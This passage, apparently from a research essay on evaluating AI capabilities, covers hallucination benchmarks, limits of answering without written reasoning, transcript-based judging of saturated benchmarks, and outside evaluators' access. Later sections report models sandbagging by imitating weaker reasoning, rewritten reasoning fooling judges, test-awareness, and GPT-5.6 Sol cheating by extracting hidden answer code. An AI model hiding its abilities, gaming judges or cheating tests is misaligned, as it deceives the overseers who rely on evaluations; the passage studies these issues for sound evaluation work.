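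The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a benchmark of factual questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), to measure how often models give wrong answers instead of declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions, and GPT-5 about 49. The benchmark's main index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and only three leading models scored above zero.

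A year later, the rates still differed widely. Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). It reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

How often a model declines depends on its caution as well as its knowledge. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A model following this policy would decline 100 questions on which it was 45% sure, although it would have got about 45 of them right. Such caution is good in an assistant, but it misleads evaluators testing for dangerous knowledge, because a person with bad intentions could try all 100 guesses. "I don't know" is also the easiest reply for an uncooperative system to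 fake. These evaluators therefore have reason to require an answer to every question, and to test separately with the option to decline.

### Repeating and varying the question

Asking the same question again shows how consistently the system answers, though it doesn't rule out luck. Kelly and colleagues, at Google, built their benchmark to measure this consistency. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three variants that have different names, layouts or details but the same logic. They kept a group only if at least three out of four people solved the original.

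Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If a model was right c times out of six, the probability that four of its answers drawn at random are all right is

C(c,4) / C(6,4)

where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four answers out of c. This is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four, and 0 for three or fewer. The strictest score multiplies the results for the four questions in a group, so it estimates the chance of getting 16 answers right out of 16.

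| Model | One try | At least 1 of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 6.6 percentage points on a single try to 29.4 points when all 16 had to be right.

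Some of this widening occurs because small error rates add up over 16 answers. But if GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors mostly fell on a few questions that it always got wrong. Evaluators learn little about a model like that by repeating a question and more by varying it. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

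Testing a skill with a single question can be misleading. On one of the four variants in one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed, and 78 of the 108 answers were wrong. The other three variants together produced 11 wrong answers out of 324. An evaluator who used only the hard variant would have concluded that nearly every leading model lacked the skill, but would have concluded the opposite from any of the others. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one question.

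Which column matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company that plans to automate a routine job cares about the last column. Someone worried about a dangerous ability cares more about whether the model can ever succeed, since an attacker can often try again. By that measure, nearly all the models had nearly all of these skills.

The percentages don't describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of an earlier set of models had failed. Individual people solved 91% of the original questions, but nobody asked them to answer the variants or repeat their answers, so there is no human score for consistency. Refusals also counted as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts, and its score for all 16 answers would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0% if refusals and other missing answers had counted as correct.

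### Why a transformer needs to write

All these formats let the model work out its answer before giving it. Forbidding written working is different because of how language models compute.

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which produce one token at a time. For each token, a transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text in parallel, using results from the layer below. The model can therefore do a huge amount of work at once, but the number of layers limits how long a calculation can be when each step depends on the previous one. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model can write down an intermediate result and continue the calculation from the first layer.

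A model might be given a list of instructions for rearranging five cups on a table and asked for their final order. If it writes down the new order after each instruction, it can follow a list of any length, as long as it has room to write, but if it must state the final order at once, it has to combine all the instructions in a single pass.

Complexity theorists describe what a single pass can do with a class of problems called TC⁰. It contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, if the circuit's size grows only polynomially with the input. The gates in these circuits can take any number of inputs, and some of them output the majority value. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering:

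| Tokens written, for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading, including the cups |
| A polynomial number | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The positive results come from a construction in which the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, at one step per token. They assume a slightly idealized transformer and show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) similarly shows that a transformer with T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can. According to a survey,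 *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written reasoning inside TC⁰.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) express these limits in terms of test scores, defining the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit with a fixed number of layers can reach on it. Replacing a model's written reasoning with anything that doesn't depend on what that reasoning says, such as filler or a copy of the question, brings the model's accuracy down to the ceiling or below, however the model was trained.

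In one version of the cup problem, each instruction amounts to an even number of swaps, and the cups can end up in 60 different orders. As the list of instructions grows, no transformer that makes a fixed number of passes can do noticeably better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. This result depends on the widely believed conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up.

These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, and they predict much less about a short question. A model can merge neighboring instructions in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. Eight instructions take three rounds of merging and a million take only 20, so a model with dozens of layers could in principle handle a very long list in one pass, though it may not have learned to. When He and colleagues trained small transformers to answer without writing anything first, accuracy stayed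 high only up to a certain list length, and that length increased with the number of layers.

Nobody has proved that factoring lies outside TC⁰, but no known method fits into a fixed number of layers. If the sealed system is a transformer that may write only "yes" or "no", its evaluator should expect wrong answers about the factors of large numbers, even if the system could factor them when allowed to write out intermediate steps.

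### Measurements with written reasoning forbidden

He and colleagues also tested open reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. They let each model write its reasoning, deleted the text, and made the model answer without it. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points on AIME and 500 problems from MATH. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as deleting all the text. Part of the fall may occur because a model trained to reason in writing has had little practice at answering without doing so.

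Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested stronger models in December 2025 for *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. The main set contained 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly for middle-school students. Each prompt included ten worked examples of the format and told the model to give only a number. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:" so that the number had to come next.

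Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems this way, compared with 90.6% when it could use up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Without that reasoning, it solved about half of the problems that Opus 4.5 itself estimated would take a strong high-school competitor three or four minutes. For instance, it correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, but not the three-digit palindromes divisible by 11.

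Greenblatt then added meaningless text before the answer. Counting from 1 to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, as did adding 300 words of dummy Latin or stating the problem five times. Because this text contains no intermediate results, it adds no sequential steps to the calculation, only more positions at which the model can compute in parallel. This may explain why the gain is much smaller than the gain from real reasoning. Earlier models didn't benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites experiments in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without, and warns against assuming that this would hold for larger models.

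The effect of adding text that gives no new information about the problem is hard to predict. On arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, Gemini 3 Pro scored 53% when answering immediately, 68% when the prompt stated the problem ten times, and 32% when the prompt included a count to 100. An evaluator who tried only one version could have been wrong by a factor of two about what the model can do without writing out its steps.

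Memorization is a particular danger in these tests because a model can recall an answer without working it out. On well-known sets, including MATH and past AIME papers, Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80 to 90% of the problems correctly, and it did equally well on hard and easy ones. Greenblatt took this as a sign of memorization and collected more obscure problems instead.

Small models can fail even at two-step questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on people's birth years. Every model scored at least 99% when it had to look up one fact. When it first had to identify another person and then find the year, without writing the name down, most models did little better than guessing. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

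The latest large models do far better on easy questions, but the same pattern appears when they write less reasoning. Kelly and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon at a low reasoning setting, which cut its average reasoning from about 6,600 tokens to 29. The share of groups with all 16 answers right fell from 97.5% to 55.1% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for visual ones. Performance fell most on tasks that consist of successive steps, as the theory would suggest. The low setting is a milder restriction than Greenblatt's, since the models could still put working in the visible answer.

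### A weaker system on the same channel

In Greenblatt's experiment, Opus 4.5 answered the same problems with and without room to reason, ending with a single number each time. Its score doubled when it could reason, even though the final answers had the same bandwidth. Forbidding reasoning therefore prevents the calculations behind the higher score, rather than just hiding them from the evaluator.

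This matters most for failures. If Opus 4.5 can solve with reasoning every problem that it solves at once, then it fails on half of the problems within its ability when it has to answer at once. A wrong answer is at most twice as likely from a model that couldn't solve the problem under any conditions, so it provides at most one bit of evidence that the ability is missing. A wrong answer on a long list of cup instructions provides no evidence, because a model that can't write will fail 59 times in 60 whether it could follow the list easily in writing or couldn't follow it at all.

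Success on a test that prevents a model from writing out its reasoning is much better evidence of its unrestricted ability than failure is. A model that solves a problem without written reasoning can almost certainly solve it with written reasoning, unless it just remembered the answer. Such tests can therefore set a lower limit on an ability. A report that a model failed one needs to state the restriction.

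These tests are the right ones for one question, which is how much a model can work out without leaving a written trace. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* addresses it by measuring a model's longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through readable text, an idea it takes from a 2026 Google DeepMind paper. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers limits the length of that chain. Some proposed designs would let a model pass internal results from step to step without turning them into words. A ban on writing would restrict such a model much less, and an evaluator who read everything it wrote could still miss most of its reasoning.

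## Experiments that restrict how much of the transcript the evaluator reads

An evaluator can also let a model work without restriction and then read only part of what it wrote. The model keeps its full ability, so any loss of accuracy in the evaluation comes from what the evaluator misses.

Saturated benchmarks give researchers a practical reason to study this. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score close to 100%, so its scores no longer show which model is better. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions tested whether evaluators can still tell the models apart by reading transcripts of how they solved each task.

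### Predicting ability from solved problems

The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. They used models from one half-year, whose abilities they had already measured, as references to predict the abilities of models from the next. A task counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The researchers used item response theory to calculate each new model's true ability from the remaining, harder tasks.

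The evaluator was a program that received transcripts from up to 100 saturated tasks, but only those the model had answered correctly. Every new model therefore had a perfect score on this evidence, so the program had to predict each model's performance on harder tasks from how that model reached its answers. The main results cover 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026, across science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. Each prediction used seven or eight reference models.

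| Method | How it predicts ability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Gives every new model the average ability of the reference models | 1.37 |
| Text features | Counts things like length, tool calls and hedging words | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | Uses a language model's numerical summary of each transcript | 1.01 |
| Absolute scoring | Has an AI judge rate each transcript from 1 to 10 | 1.01 |
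| Pairwise judging | Has an AI judge pick which of two transcripts came from the more capable model | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging reduced the squared error 5.3-fold, to 0.26. Its predictions were typically off by about half a unit on the ability scale, compared with about 1.2 units for the baseline. For comparison, the strong model GLM-5.2 was 1.7 units above the small model gpt-oss-20b in science. The other three methods had lower average errors than the baseline, but they didn't beat it reliably once the researchers allowed for the uncertainty of each prediction.

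To turn a judge's preferences into a number, the researchers first had it compare the reference models with each other. This showed how strongly its preferences responded to a known gap in ability. The judge then compared the new model with each reference model. If it preferred the new model in w out of n comparisons, the estimated gap between the two was

ln((w + 1) / (n − w + 1)) / k

where k is the judge's sensitivity. With k = 1, a judge that prefers the new model 15 times out of 20 places it ln(16/6), or about 1 unit, above the reference. With k = 0.5, the same preferences imply a gap of about 2 units, because a less sensitive judge shows such a clear preference only when the gap is large. The final prediction was a weighted average of these estimates, pulled slightly toward the average of the reference models.

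gpt-oss-20b solved one of the paper's physics questions in 722 characters by recalling a standard result, while GLM-5.2 derived the result in 2,141 characters. The judge rated both transcripts 6 out of 10, but in a direct comparison it preferred the one from GLM-5.2, the stronger model, whichever it read first. The judge gave GLM-5.2 credit for including a derivation without checking that it was correct, and missed a slip that gave the sum of two squares as 1 instead of 2.

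### How large the gain really is

The baseline assumes that new models are no better than the average of the previous generation, which is rarely true. Part of the 5.3-fold gain therefore comes from recognizing that the whole new generation is stronger. According to the paper's overall ability estimates, the eight new coding models of early 2026 were so similar that assigning each one the group's true average would have produced a squared error of about 0.11, the same as pairwise judging. Nobody would have known that average in advance, but the comparison suggests that the judge did little to separate those eight models. The coding models of late 2025 varied more. Assigning each of them their group's average would have produced an error of about 0.6, against 0.17 for pairwise judging, so the judge does seem to have told those models apart.

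The tasks were also not fully saturated, since weaker models could still fail them. When the researchers kept only tasks that every reference model and every new model had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's. It was 19% in coding, 40% in cybersecurity and 81% in mathematics. In science it was 118%, which means that reading the transcripts was worse than ignoring them. For a benchmark that can't separate any of the models, the reduction in error is therefore closer to twofold than fivefold.

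### Removing parts of the transcript

The researchers then cut each transcript into thirds and removed one at a time. In mathematics and coding, no single third was necessary. Removing the middle third raised the error somewhat in science and cybersecurity, and removing the last third raised it by 0.43 in cybersecurity. When the judge read only one third, any third was enough to beat the baseline in coding, but only the last third was enough in cybersecurity.

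Removing one kind of content from the whole transcript often increased the evaluator's error more. These tests used 40 tasks instead of 100, so the errors for complete transcripts differ slightly from those in the main results.

| Field | Baseline | Complete transcript | Without reasoning | Without tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.94 | No tools in these tasks |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 | No tools in these tasks |
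| Coding | 2.14 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The length of each part of a transcript is a poor guide to how much it helps the judge. Tool use, meaning the agent's commands and their results, made up about half of the text in both coding and cybersecurity. Removing it had no effect in coding but roughly quadrupled the error in cybersecurity. Reasoning made up over 90% of the text in both science and mathematics. Without it, predictions in science became worse than the baseline, while the error in mathematics rose so little that the increase could be chance. Removing the model's ordinary messages made no significant difference in any field. The paper doesn't establish why tool use mattered in cybersecurity but not in coding. Perhaps a coding agent's reasoning already describes what its commands did, so the judge loses little when the commands and results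 are removed.

Adding transcripts didn't always help. For mathematics in early 2026, predictions got worse as the judge read more tasks. A judge with a consistent bias makes the same mistake on each new transcript, so further comparisons only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

### New kinds of model

Pairwise judging failed most clearly in early 2025, when reasoning models first appeared among the new models. In mathematics, its squared error was 0.24 for the three new models that were not reasoning models and 6.20 for the five that were. The judge placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Its unfamiliarity with long reasoning text may explain part of this, but deleting that text reduced the error only to 3.37. The researchers concluded that the relationship between how a model writes and what it can do had changed in a way the judge could not capture. The method based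 on text features did far worse, with an average squared error of 578 in mathematics, probably because the new transcripts were unlike any in the reference set.

A jump in ability seems to cause less error in pairwise judging than a change in how models work. In the main results, the error grew with the time between the new models and the reference models, but not with how far the new models were ahead of the strongest reference model. For the science models of early 2026, the error was 0.25 with references from late 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023. The error grew in the same way when the researchers predicted older models from newer ones.

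In science and mathematics, pairwise judging failed to improve on the baseline in four of ten tests across all periods, including one as recent as early 2026, in mathematics. In the main results, its advantage was statistically reliable only in coding and cybersecurity. Agents in these fields can take very different routes to a correct result, which gives the judge more to compare.

The main results come from models whose reasoning anyone can read. Companies often withhold the reasoning of their leading models, so the researchers also tested six closed models on coding tasks with all reasoning hidden: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six. But coding is the field where the judge could lose the most information and still beat the baseline. The researchers didn't repeat this test in science, where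 hiding open models' reasoning had made predictions worse than the baseline.

### Partial progress, quality and time saved

Other researchers have used transcripts to correct or supplement a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined 13 agents on a simulated airline help desk with 50 tasks. The score was the share of tasks that an agent completed on all five of its attempts. Using the transcripts, they found 25 tasks with errors, such as instructions that contradicted the airline's policy or mistakes in the database. Without these tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. On average, the agents had completed less than 2% of the faulty tasks on all five attempts, and those failures revealed almost nothing about their ability. However, the search began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so it was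 more likely to find errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them.

Passing results can also differ in quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores on the help desk, but customers were about four times as successful at talking GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a finding that software maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark.

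Failed runs sometimes contain evidence of ability too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which collected 21,730 agent runs, describes a benchmark that told agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the information it needed but declined to answer because it wasn't sure the information was enough. A reader of the transcript could see that the search had succeeded.

If part of a run is enough to predict its result, an evaluator can stop the run early. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes recording such a prediction in place of the benchmark score. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a predictor stopped 45% of runs early on one benchmark and 37% on another, and its predictions for those runs were correct 84% and 90% of the time. Recording those predictions as scores would therefore give the wrong result for about one in six of the stopped runs on the first benchmark. *Disentangling Task Difficulty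 from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a predictor can do well just by recognizing hard tasks, so the paper compares successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task.

Transcripts of everyday work can show how much time a model saves. Anthropic had Claude estimate this for 100,000 conversations, and its average estimate was about 80%. To check the method, Anthropic had Claude estimate how long 1,000 software tasks took from their titles and descriptions. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates.

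METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, applied a similar method to 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff. The judge read summaries of the coding agent's actions and the code changes. Its estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human ones, though there were only 34 human estimates to compare. The staff appeared to finish their tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster with AI. METR regards this as a soft upper bound on the real productivity gain, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise skip. They also tend to give it tasks they expect it to manage, so a high success rate doesn't show how well it would do on other tasks.

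Epoch AI, a research organization, applied the method to finished code changes and their descriptions from a public OpenAI project, without the transcripts. Its three AI judges agreed closely on which changes were larger, but for a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. As in the pairwise judging result, the judges were better at comparing pieces of work than at estimating a number for a single one. These figures measure what a person and a model achieve together, which can differ from what the model can do alone.

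### Whether written reasoning shows how the model got its answer

In the saturation experiments, much of the judge's signal came from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how closely the text follows the computation. They interrupted two large open models partway through their reasoning and made them answer at once. They also trained probes to predict the eventual answer from the models' internal activity, and asked another model to infer it from the text so far.

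On MMLU, where most questions require only recall, the first two methods often found the final answer near the start, which means the model had settled on it long before a reader of the text could tell what it would be. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the three methods improved at more similar rates, which suggests that the model was using its written steps to reach the answer. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also found that probes can detect when a model commits to its answer, in several model families.

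Saturated tasks are easy for the model, so the text is least likely to record how it found its answer. Even when a step matters, judges have trouble identifying it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times from each step of their reasoning to see how often they reached the same final answer. In one example, a model looked for its own mistakes in two steps that read almost identically. The first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

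For one small model, fewer than 2% of steps changed that chance by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues trained judges to find these steps. Among the 0.5% of steps that the stronger judges rated most important, 55 to 60% were actually important in solutions with a wrong answer, but only 8 to 16% in correct ones. The judges in the saturation experiments read only correct solutions, so they probably weren't identifying the important steps.

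Their predictions could still be accurate. A patient may tell an experienced doctor from a student by how each explains a diagnosis, even if neither explanation describes how they reached it. Similarly, a judge needs only some feature of the writing that correlates with ability. But such a feature can stop predicting ability when developers train models differently, as happened in early 2025.

*C2-Faith* (2026) deleted steps from complete reasoning and found that judges consistently overestimated how much remained. An evaluator reading a shortened transcript may therefore not realize that anything important is missing. But more text isn't always safer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of the answers to a set of factual questions when only 23.2% were correct, and it accepted even more after reading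 the reasoning behind them.

### Models that do not cooperate

The saturation experiments assume that both the new and the reference models are trying to solve the tasks, and that better models leave recognizably better transcripts. When both assumptions hold, a judge can help an evaluator decide which models to test on harder tasks.

A system could hide its ability by answering every easy question correctly while writing the clumsy reasoning of a weaker model. Its perfect score would look normal, and the judge would underestimate its ability. Mahran's emulation theorem allows for such an imitation. In an experiment reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators who relied heavily on transcripts classified only one of five models correctly when some of the five hid their abilities.

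A high estimate of ability is also weaker evidence than a solved problem, since even an incapable system can make its derivation longer and more confident. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) showed that rewriting an agent's reasoning, without changing its actions, could greatly increase how often judges mistook failures for successes. Tool results that the system can't edit reduce this risk, but they protect less against concealment, because a system can hide its ability by choosing worse commands.

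## What outside evaluators of deployed models are shown

An outside evaluator of a commercial model sees only what the developer agrees to show. In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that sending prompts and reading replies was not enough for a serious audit. They wanted auditors to have access to the model's internals and to information about how the developer built and tested it. Since then, evaluators have gained some of this information, but few have reported access to internals.

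### What each kind of access can support

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three depths. Black-box access covers only the model's outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities, or permission to fine-tune the model. White-box access covers all of the model's internal activity and any kind of further training. The table below also includes summaries of reasoning, which some companies show instead of the reasoning itself.

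| What the evaluator gets | Depth | What it can show about capability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text | Black-box | The model can do at least the tasks it completes | A failure may be a refusal, a slip or concealment |
| Summarized reasoning | Black-box | Roughly how the model approached a task, and often whether it tried | The summary may omit the guess or error that mattered |
| Full reasoning | Black-box | Why many attempts failed, and whether better prompts or tools might help | The text may not reflect the computation |
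| Token probabilities | Grey-box | How likely the model is to give a particular short answer | They help less when long reasoning comes before the answer |
| Fine-tuning | Grey-box | Whether training brings out an ability that prompts did not | The evaluator needs good examples of the task |
| Internals | White-box | Whether the model registers something it doesn't write down | Finding nothing is hard to interpret |

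Evaluators with black-box access may also get different versions of the model, such as a "helpful-only" version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. This version helps evaluators distinguish refusal from inability, even when they see only the final text.

Token probabilities mainly reduce the number of answers an evaluator needs. If a model picks the right option 30% of the time, an evaluator needs about 525 answers to measure this rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points. A service that returns the option's probability gives the rate in one answer. The reduction is smaller for a model that reasons first, because the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning it wrote, which varies between answers.

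A model's full written reasoning may also become less informative as models do more without it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that Astra could do mathematical tasks of about 30 minutes with no written chain of thought ("CoT"). The paper's forecasters had expected models to reach this level only by the end of the decade.

Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows what access to a model's internals can add. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from a behavioral audit, and a judge scored them. The judge found that in 43% of the transcripts, the model had internally treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. An evaluator who saw only the text could have missed many of these cases. But cheema (2026) objects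 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior. We therefore can't tell from the 43% whether test scores overstate or understate what the model can do.

### Access before release

A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), based largely on the companies' own statements, lists the deepest access that any outside evaluator had before release:

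| Company and model | Deepest access | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Version without safety training or filters | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Safety filters switched off | Over 3 weeks, up to 5 |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Version without safety training or filters | Over 5 weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Version without safety training or filters | Not stated |

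All of this is black-box access by Charnock and colleagues' definition. The comparison found no mention of outside testing for models from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Anthropic gave early versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Charnock and colleagues report that each had less than a week with them. The Institute varied key features of its test environments to check its findings. Apollo was concerned that the model's low rates of deception might be partly due to its awareness of being tested. In a few days, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed.

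### What METR could and could not conclude

METR's 2026 reports are unusually specific about access. For its June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model. METR wrote that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities of Mythos 5 with these tasks". It needed more hard tasks, so a wider output channel alone wouldn't have let it set an upper bound. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fit the existing trend and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported this conclusion.

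OpenAI provided more for METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR received the final model with its raw reasoning, a "railfree" version, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and answers to a questionnaire. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it treated these attempts:

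| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

An evaluator who saw only pass or fail would have counted the successful cheats as successes and reached the highest estimate. METR could detect cheating but still didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

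METR's September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, the model's developer: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests, which it ran over ten business days with the model's reasoning visible. The system card, Anthropic's published document about the model, then described METR's findings as "consistent with" the company's own assessment that progress was in line with current trends. Both conclusions drew on many of the same facts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would be. If Anthropic's benchmark scores contained a mistake, METR could easily have repeated it.

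METR had ten business days of API access for its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which used five tasks. METR said its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies, so it did not present the evaluation as proof that the model was below such a threshold.

### What evaluators may publish

Developers can also restrict a second channel, the one from the evaluator to the public. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw much more internal information than in its evaluations of individual models. It could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR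 was allowed to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't use the table to check METR's reasoning.

METR couldn't settle the question with more access either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about it.

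Redactions can matter much less. Those in METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 covered longer extracts of the model's reasoning, details of an "assurance checklist" and some context about an interim report. Sato, who worked on the evaluation, said none of the redactions affected the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. An attestation like this is effectively a yes-or-no answer from the developer, which carries at most one bit of information.

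A reviewer may have no contact with the model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's report. A reviewer in this position can find errors in an argument but can't find an ability that the developer's tests missed. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. It later announced new terms for independent evaluators, which the reviewers expected to govern future work.

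OpenAI could legally stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on confidential information, but METR did not change any conclusions in response to OpenAI's review. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### What token probabilities revealed

Companies have reason to be careful about sharing token probabilities. In 2024, two groups used them to infer the width of commercial models, which is the number of values a model uses internally to represent each token. A model computes its scores for tens of thousands of possible next tokens from a few thousand such values, which leaves a mathematical pattern in the scores that reveals the width.

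In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and co-authors found that two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For under $20, they also recovered the entire layer that turns the models' internal values into token scores. They also determined gpt-3.5-turbo's width and estimated that recovering the same layer from it would cost under $2,000. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson and co-authors estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096, using queries that cost under $1,000.

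OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make such inferences harder. OpenAI, for instance, stopped users from combining the returned probabilities with another setting that the cheap method relied on. The inference became more expensive but remained possible, because Carlini and co-authors had also described slower methods that didn't need the probabilities.

Finlayson and co-authors pointed out that outsiders could use the same information to detect certain changes to a model. Restricting it to protect trade secrets can therefore make it harder to check whether a company is still serving the model that evaluators tested. Evaluators can learn very little about a model's capability from its width, because models of the same width can differ greatly in their training and number of layers.

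### Estimating a model's size from what it remembers

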